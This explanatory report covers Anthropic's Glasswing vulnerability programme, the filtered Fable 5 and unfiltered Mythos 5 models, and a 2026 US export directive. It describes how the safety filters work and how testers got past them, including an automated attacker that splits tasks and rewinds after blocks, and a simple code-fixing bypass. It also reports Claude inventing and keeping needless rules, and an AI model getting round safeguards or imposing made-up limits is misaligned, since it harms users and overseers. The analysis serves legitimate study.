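By 22 May, after about a month of work, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks' latest release included more than five times as many patches as usual. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

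Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000, because publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic follows an industry convention under which the finder publishes details 90 days after discovering a flaw or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The delay gives users time to install the patch.

Separately from the partners' work, Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. It published more detailed figures for these, with counts for each stage from finding a possible flaw to repairing it. The November figures below include flaws found by other Claude models.

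| Stage | Serious flaws, 22 May | Flaws of all severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged a possible flaw | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| People checked it | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Checkers confirmed that it was real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 | 629 |

By May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 165 were not real and 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated, so its estimate was too high for more than a third of them. Anthropic still expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to prove both real and serious.

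A computer can search for flaws in many projects at once, but each later stage takes people's time. Someone must reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, check whether a patch already exists and write a report. A maintainer must then design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and users must install it. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to help with the checking, but people had checked only 17 per cent of the possible flaws by November.

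The shortage of labour therefore affected Anthropic as well as the maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement on 8 October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Companies repairing their own code did not have to persuade an overworked volunteer to make the change, and they moved much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a weaker, publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

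In May Anthropic gave three reasons why few open-source flaws had been patched: many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had repaired flaws without announcing it, and the model was adding work to an already overloaded system. By November the first reason explained much less. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patched flaws by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the outstanding flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Unannounced repairs would shorten that time.

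Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, was more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic's notes on the dashboard do not explain the difference. By either count, maintainers had repaired only a small share of what Anthropic had reported.

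Garrity also asked how Anthropic could claim that 94 per cent of the findings it had checked were real when its ledger contained more than 1,600 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate counts duplicates as real, along with genuine flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. It measures whether the model found a real flaw, not whether the report was useful to a maintainer.

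The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, illustrates the difference. In April Willison quoted its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, as saying that AI reports had become much better and were taking him hours a day. By 6 November Stenberg had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scans, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirming six as low in severity. One project is a small sample, and others may have had better results, but the maintainers had to do the work of rejecting those 19 reports. Anthropic's Open Source Security Scanner, launched in October, lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, which shifts work from Anthropic's checkers to the maintainers.

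VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity took this as evidence that the launch had exaggerated the danger. The evidence is weak because maintainers often repair a flaw before anyone publishes it, and a successful defensive programme would also produce a low number. The count does not include attacks that a public release might have made possible.

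### The rules on sharing findings

At first, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. A bank that found a flaw in a product used by hundreds of smaller banks could not freely warn those banks. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers learned they were members.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, objected in a May letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He also encouraged OpenAI and other companies to take the same approach. The letter became public as Anthropic announced looser terms. Quartz reported that the company had started telling partners about the change the week before, so the letter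 was probably not the only cause. Financial regulators had also pressed for wider sharing.

Partners may now disclose that they belong to the programme and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. They must still allow time for patches and withhold details that attackers could use. Anthropic said it had changed the rules as the programme matured so that key information could reach defenders outside it.

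The original rule served the partners' interest in secrecy but disadvantaged organisations outside the agreement. The new rule reduces that disadvantage by allowing partners to share findings, but does not require them to. A partner may have commercial reasons not to share. For example, a security company could gain an advantage by protecting its own customers before its competitors learn of a flaw.

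### Defenders and countries outside the programme

Looser sharing rules gave outsiders more information but no access to the model. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported critics' complaint that 40 to 50 organisations still learned what the model could find before everyone else. Partners can also use the model to search their own unusual or outdated code, while an outsider depends on someone else finding a flaw in software they both use.

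Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the June expansion but doubted how much it would help organisations with fewer resources. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, she also asked whether AI companies should set the terms and invite the members for partnerships that governments and industry have traditionally run together.

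Anthropic chose the members without criteria that governments or the organisations seeking access had agreed to. Its estimate of 100 million people affected shows why this is a problem. An attack could shut down the tax, hospital and payment systems of a country of five million people and still affect far fewer people than that. Anthropic did not treat the number as a strict minimum, but using it tends to favour large companies whose products many countries use. A small country's cybersecurity agency might be its most important defender and still rank below an American software supplier.

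The practical justification for Anthropic's approach is that one repair to a widely used product can protect millions of people, including those in countries with no partner. When places are limited, giving them to suppliers of common software probably prevents more harm than giving them to small organisations. But outsiders benefit only if suppliers produce patches and users install them. Old systems in hospitals and water companies are often hard to update, and Ji said critical infrastructure providers find repairs especially difficult.

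Choosing which countries' organisations get the model is also a political decision. Anthropic presented the programme partly as serving American security, arguing that the United States and its allies needed to keep a lead in AI. It discussed the model with American officials and planned further expansion with the US and allied governments. Countries outside those alliances had no comparable influence. Anthropic said it wanted to extend the programme much further geographically, and suggested that an independent body including companies and public institutions might eventually run such work.

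In June Anthropic still lacked the safeguards it wanted before a general release. In the meantime, it pointed defenders outside the programme to its public models and gave qualifying security teams the tools partners had developed. In August it began offering code scans by a newer model, Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), customers received the results but no direct access to the model. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocks dangerous requests.

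On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. If so, withholding Mythos Preview could only delay wide access to such abilities, and the benefit depended on how much software defenders repaired in the meantime. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while about 200 organisations had access at the time.

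## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model at two access levels

On 9 June 2026, a week after predicting that rivals would soon have models like Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a new model of that class in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters that redirect risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Project Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic charged the same for both: $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million the model produced. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much.

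In April Anthropic thought its safeguards were too weak for a general release, but by June it judged them strong enough. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that the company wanted to release the model both safely and quickly, and accepted filters stricter than it would have liked. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

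### What the filters hold back

The system card for the two models shows how much a user loses when a request goes to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic repeated its Firefox 147 test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 per cent of 250 attempts, compared with 70.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about as strong as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, but no model the institute had tested could finish a newer simulation with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine.

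Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but its separate Frontier Compliance Framework has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to carry out a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 and chose to add the new filters because the model performed so strongly in tests.

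In biology, Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of the next threshold, which concerns new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought an unfiltered Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

One of its tests involved the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Without special training for the task, it beat AI models built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

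### How Anthropic's filters sort a request

Fable 5's new filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of rival frontier models.

For cybersecurity, the check has two stages. A probe, a small detector, reads the main model's internal activity on every request. If the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers. Anthropic gave most weight to long tasks in which a model works through many steps, because these allow large-scale abuse.

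After the launch, Anthropic published a more detailed, four-part version of the categories it had used to monitor Glasswing partners.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging water or power systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
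| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs, taking malware apart to understand it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The rule on finding flaws applies the idea of marginal risk to individual requests. If other widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. If only Fable 5 could find it, Anthropic wants the filter to block the request. As other models improve, a request that was too dangerous in June could become acceptable a few months later.

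Anthropic wrote that, for high-risk dual uses, legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A filter that reads only the conversation cannot reliably establish either, so Anthropic blocks more requests than it considers dangerous and allows only those that look very clearly safe. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

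Anthropic went further in biology and deliberately blocked almost everything at launch. Here too, honest and harmful work can look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the disease-causing organism, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explained that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists had to wait so that programmers, lawyers and everyone else could have the model sooner. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, as they had before the launch.

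### What the user sees

In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers a blocked request automatically and the user receives a notice. When programmers connect their own products to Fable 5, a blocked request fails by default and returns a code giving the category of the refusal. They can write their own fallback or ask Anthropic to pass such requests to Opus. If a small business does neither, its product may stop working for a customer who asks about a virus.

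According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), the filter for rival AI development could at first alter Claude's answers to certain questions about language-model research without explanation. After complaints, Anthropic replaced this hidden version on 10 June with a visible fallback to Opus. Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, admitted that it had been wrong not to tell users.

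Anthropic justified this filter on public safety grounds, saying it feared speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Infobae, citing Wired, described the purpose as stopping competitors from using Fable 5 to build rival systems, which Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited. Both accounts can be true, because slowing a careless rival also protects Anthropic's market position. One heading in the system card uses the term "competitive use safeguards" for the measures. The distillation filter similarly prevents the spread of copies without safeguards and protects an expensive product from imitation.

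At launch Anthropic also required business customers to accept 30 days' storage of all their traffic on models of this class, including traffic sent through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. The data helps Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests and find mistaken blocks, but companies that had relied on Anthropic storing nothing lost that protection. From September eligible customers could again use Fable models without having their traffic stored.

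### How many harmful requests the filters stopped

Anthropic's clearest figure comes from ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually done some work before the filter acted.

Real attackers disguise their requests, so Anthropic built an automated attacker that could split a task into harmless-looking pieces and go back a step whenever a filter stopped it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent, and Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent.

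Outsiders also looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all dangerous tasks. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against a similar set of filters on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks and no universal ones. Real attacks would be harder to defend against, because contest participants could not automate their attempts through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

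The UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a method that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the method sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, though it did not reliably complete one. Trajectory Labs, another tester, got Opus 4.8 with similar filters to exploit a flaw in Firefox, and needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version.

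Anthropic expected the filters to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and hoped this would give it time to notice the attack. The filters protect the public only from the abilities that Fable 5 adds to those of Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale. For biology, Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered model, for example by stealing the weights.

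### How a small error rate blocks many honest users

Anthropic reported at launch that the filters acted in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Even at that low rate, most of the blocked users may be honest, because harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests and 100 of them come from people planning harm. A filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests, so it stops 99. It also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 999 honest requests. For each harmful request it stops, the filter turns away about ten honest ones, although it is right 99 per cent of the time about both groups. The general rule is:

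honest blocks per harmful block = (false-block rate × honest requests) ÷ (catch rate × harmful requests)

| Honest requests wrongly blocked | Honest users turned away | Harmful requests stopped | Share of blocks that fall on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 4,995 | 99 | 98 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 999 | 99 | 91 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 | 99 | 50 per cent |

An average also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose 2,000 of the honest requests come from security and biology professionals, and all 999 mistaken blocks fall on them. About half of their requests then fail, while a person who uses the model for spreadsheets has none blocked.

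The filter may still be worth having. If a mistaken block costs an honest user $10 in lost time, the 999 mistaken blocks cost about $10,000. The filter breaks even if the 99 harmful requests would have caused an average of about $100 of damage each, and a single successful attack on a hospital would cost far more. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them reduces the cost of each mistake. But the filter brings no benefit when a blocked attacker gets the same help elsewhere, so its value depends on how many attackers have no substitute, which Anthropic does not know precisely.

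### Complaints from the people most affected

Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's security group X-Force, complained that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post," SC Media reported. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that legitimate security prompts set off the filters significantly more often than Anthropic's figure suggested. Terms that defenders use every day, including "impact analysis" and CVE, the standard label for a publicly catalogued flaw, were enough to trigger them. Hugging Face's response team also met refusals while dealing with an intrusion.

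Anthropic's 5 per cent is the share of sessions, averaged over all users, in which a filter acted on any request, harmful or honest. The practitioner mistakenly described it as a false-positive rate. Security workers could have had most of their sessions interrupted while the average stayed under 5 per cent, so the practitioner's experience does not contradict the figure.

Researchers objected on similar grounds. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash when it emerged that Fable 5 would pass biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions to an earlier model. Anthropic had promoted the release partly on its achievements in drug design, so the scientists with the most reason to want it were among those who could not fully use it. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

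Another published measure makes the effect on users look smaller than it was. In a test of sensitive but acceptable requests, Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent when developers used it directly and 0.49 per cent in Anthropic's app. The test covered general subjects such as violence and child safety, and it counted cases in which the user got no help. If Opus answers a request that Fable 5 was not allowed to handle, the refusal rate can stay near zero even though the biologist gets a weaker answer.

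Some obstacles were unrelated to the filters. Arbus said that Claude sometimes invents extra rules during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. Anthropic saw this in Fable 5 and the later Opus 5.5. As a workaround until a later model fixed the problem, it advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones. A user whose project stalls may find it hard to tell which of these causes is responsible.

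### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

On 12 June, a US government order took both models offline after a report of a way to bypass the safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic warned that this filter would also flag more legitimate requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company then loosened its filters in steps.

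| Date in 2026 | Change | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched with broad filters | Filters act in under 5 per cent of sessions |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity filter | More mistaken blocks in coding, with no figure |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85 per cent fewer biology requests passed to Opus |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 allowed to search for software flaws | About 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
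| November | Fable 5.2 released | About 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The August change mostly helped patients, students and clinicians, who could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules on what counts as harmful, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the filter on new examples. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

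According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, ordinary users could use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software but not to write exploits for them. Its filters still blocked users from attacking a network to test it and from scanning finished programs without their source code. On one coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 60.9 per cent. They are the same model, so the gap probably reflects work that the filters interrupted. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

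Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 and 40 per cent fewer biology blocks. Anthropic considered the safeguards as robust as before. They still blocked writing exploits, attacking networks to test them and most biology research.

Combining these reductions gives a rough total. If cybersecurity blocks fell by 60 per cent twice, 16 per cent of the level before September remained (0.4 × 0.4). For biology, 9 per cent of the level at launch remained (0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic measured the reductions in different products and at different times, so the true totals could be quite different. If Anthropic is right that the protection did not weaken, the fall still suggests that many of the early blocks were unnecessary for safety.

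These announcements report how much the blocks fell but not how many requests were blocked before or after. In November Arbus did not say how many conversations the filters had affected. Judging the trade-off requires knowing how many blocked requests were honest, how the rate varied by profession, and how many harmful requests got through. Anthropic could estimate the first two by having experts examine a sample of the traffic it stores. Without these figures, outsiders can see that the filters improved but can't tell whether Anthropic struck a reasonable balance at launch.

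### How an organisation gets the unblocked form

In June, existing Glasswing partners could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Other security organisations had to wait for Anthropic to set up an application process, which it planned in consultation with the US government. Anthropic planned to begin biology access with a small number of researchers, who would get a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones.

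By November there were two routes to access. Security teams apply online to the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme has covered Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet since 6 October. It is open to customers on paid plans, including those who use Claude through certain cloud services. Scientists apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. In September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government.

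Each programme gives approved users relaxed safeguards for one kind of professional work and leaves the other safeguards in place. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, although eligible security customers who already had a no-storage agreement could keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

Defenders without direct access can get the results of Mythos scans, which Anthropic has offered to customers on Claude's Enterprise plans since August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software. Anyone may use the public models to review their own code and repair known flaws, including volunteers with neither an Enterprise plan nor a place in one of these programmes.

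### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Other developers also divided access. OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme when Fable 5 came out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a way for the leading laboratories to control their models with the strongest cyber abilities and still make money from them. Axios thought this gave AI companies a new kind of power, because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

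OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later in the year and limited access to its strongest cyber tools. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares that model with one labelled GPT-6 Cyber on a hacking test, which suggests that OpenAI, like Anthropic, separates its most capable cyber version from its general model. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and GPT-6 Cyber 61 per cent, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the scores do not show which is stronger.

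OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules differ more than their products do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, whereas Anthropic added Fable 5's cybersecurity filters by choice. Outsiders could therefore check OpenAI's decisions against a stated threshold more easily than Anthropic's.

Google began with a narrower release, limiting Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security experts on 30 September 2026, much as Anthropic had first kept Mythos Preview for selected defenders. Restricting a whole model is simpler because the developer does not have to sort honest requests from harmful ones, but it shuts out translators, accountants and others whose work poses no cyber risk. Restricting only some of a model's abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, gives those people access but limits what security workers and biologists can do with the model.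 Anthropic reached that arrangement nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

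## June 2026: the US government restricts Anthropic and OpenAI models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic began offering its new model at two access levels, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers at the government's request. For GPT-2, gpt-oss and Mythos Preview, the developers had made the final decision about access.

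### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers can volunteer a powerful new model for government testing up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and officials help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A clause states that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing.

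The industry influenced the terms of the executive order. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed 90 days of government access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

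The scheme is not entirely voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA can label a model without its developer's agreement, using a test the developer cannot see or contest. The developer's only option is to decline to hand the model over.

Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. At least on paper, the government considered the interests of small defenders that had ranked low under Anthropic's test for Project Glasswing.

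### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use the two models. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and belongs to Project Glasswing.

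*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the officials' side, as given by Sacks. On this account, the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the government then reluctantly used export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

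Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a later test in which three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If these results are right, the method added almost no risk, because an attacker could have used any of the eight.

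Anthropic ran that test itself and had a commercial reason to want the result. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's position on this method. It does not rule out a more dangerous method, and the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one before launch.

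Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet block every bypass, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt all new releases if it became the general standard. This objection is strong if officials acted because a bypass existed. It is weaker if they acted because Anthropic refused to fix it, since other developers could comply with a rule requiring them to repair reported faults. Anthropic did not mention any request to fix the bypass in its statement.

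### The legal power

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a company to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad. The law also covers "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

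Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations concerns goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

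It is also unclear whether answering a prompt counts as an export. A person who uses Fable 5 receives text, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export law if no underlying technology was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

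The government could respond that a foreign laboratory might copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also suggested that an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might itself be controlled technology. He considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but the letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers.

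No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

### How Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5. The exemption covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back before the version meant to be safe for the public. This makes some sense if officials trusted a list of approved users more than Anthropic's filters.

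The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Besides adding the stricter cybersecurity filter, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
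- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

According to Noqta (2026), Lutnick warned Anthropic that controls could return if "circumstances change" or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score very low on added ability but might score higher on ease of use, since the request was simple. A scale like this could have given both sides more specific criteria to debate than the word "cyberweapon", although the developers are drafting a scale that will rate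 their own products.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day officials partly released Mythos 5. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and officials asked it to begin with a small group. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI judged that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not cross the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks.

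OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI began it the next day.

No legal order required OpenAI to cooperate, and the company described its cooperation as voluntary, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). However, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations got access.

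### What the restrictions cost

| Model | Who could use it during the restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Nobody | About 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | Nobody for two weeks, then roughly 100 approved organisations | 14 days for those organisations, longer for other partners |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved customers | 13 days |

These figures measure lost time but not lost money. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that number probably includes everyone who could have used it, and many of them would have noticed little difference.

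Businesses had only hours before their service stopped. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a sales platform or programming tool might call Fable 5 in the background. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a business could depend on Fable 5 without choosing it. Opus 4.8 remained available, which limited the damage, but the law firm advised companies to check contracts and data rules before switching.

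Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* reports that Legion told the court every day of the directive disrupted its product and operations. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so Legion had not relied on it for long, and the uncertainty may matter more than losing the model. Unlike a delay before launch, which postpones an improvement, a recall can break a product that already works.

**Foreign users and governments.** People outside the United States could not vote for the officials who cut off their access, and had no say in the terms for restoring it. Project Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, but only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still asking the government to approve its other partners, in the US and abroad. The same limit still applied to Mythos 5.1 in September.

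European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in June, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that they did not discuss the directive. RUSI argues that the episode showed allies they could lose a leading model overnight. It expects more countries to build their own models or adopt open ones, as Singapore's national programme has done with the Chinese model Qwen. European and British projects of this kind were already under way, so the directive probably strengthened an existing case for them.

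Such a shift would also affect security, because American developers could no longer monitor those users.

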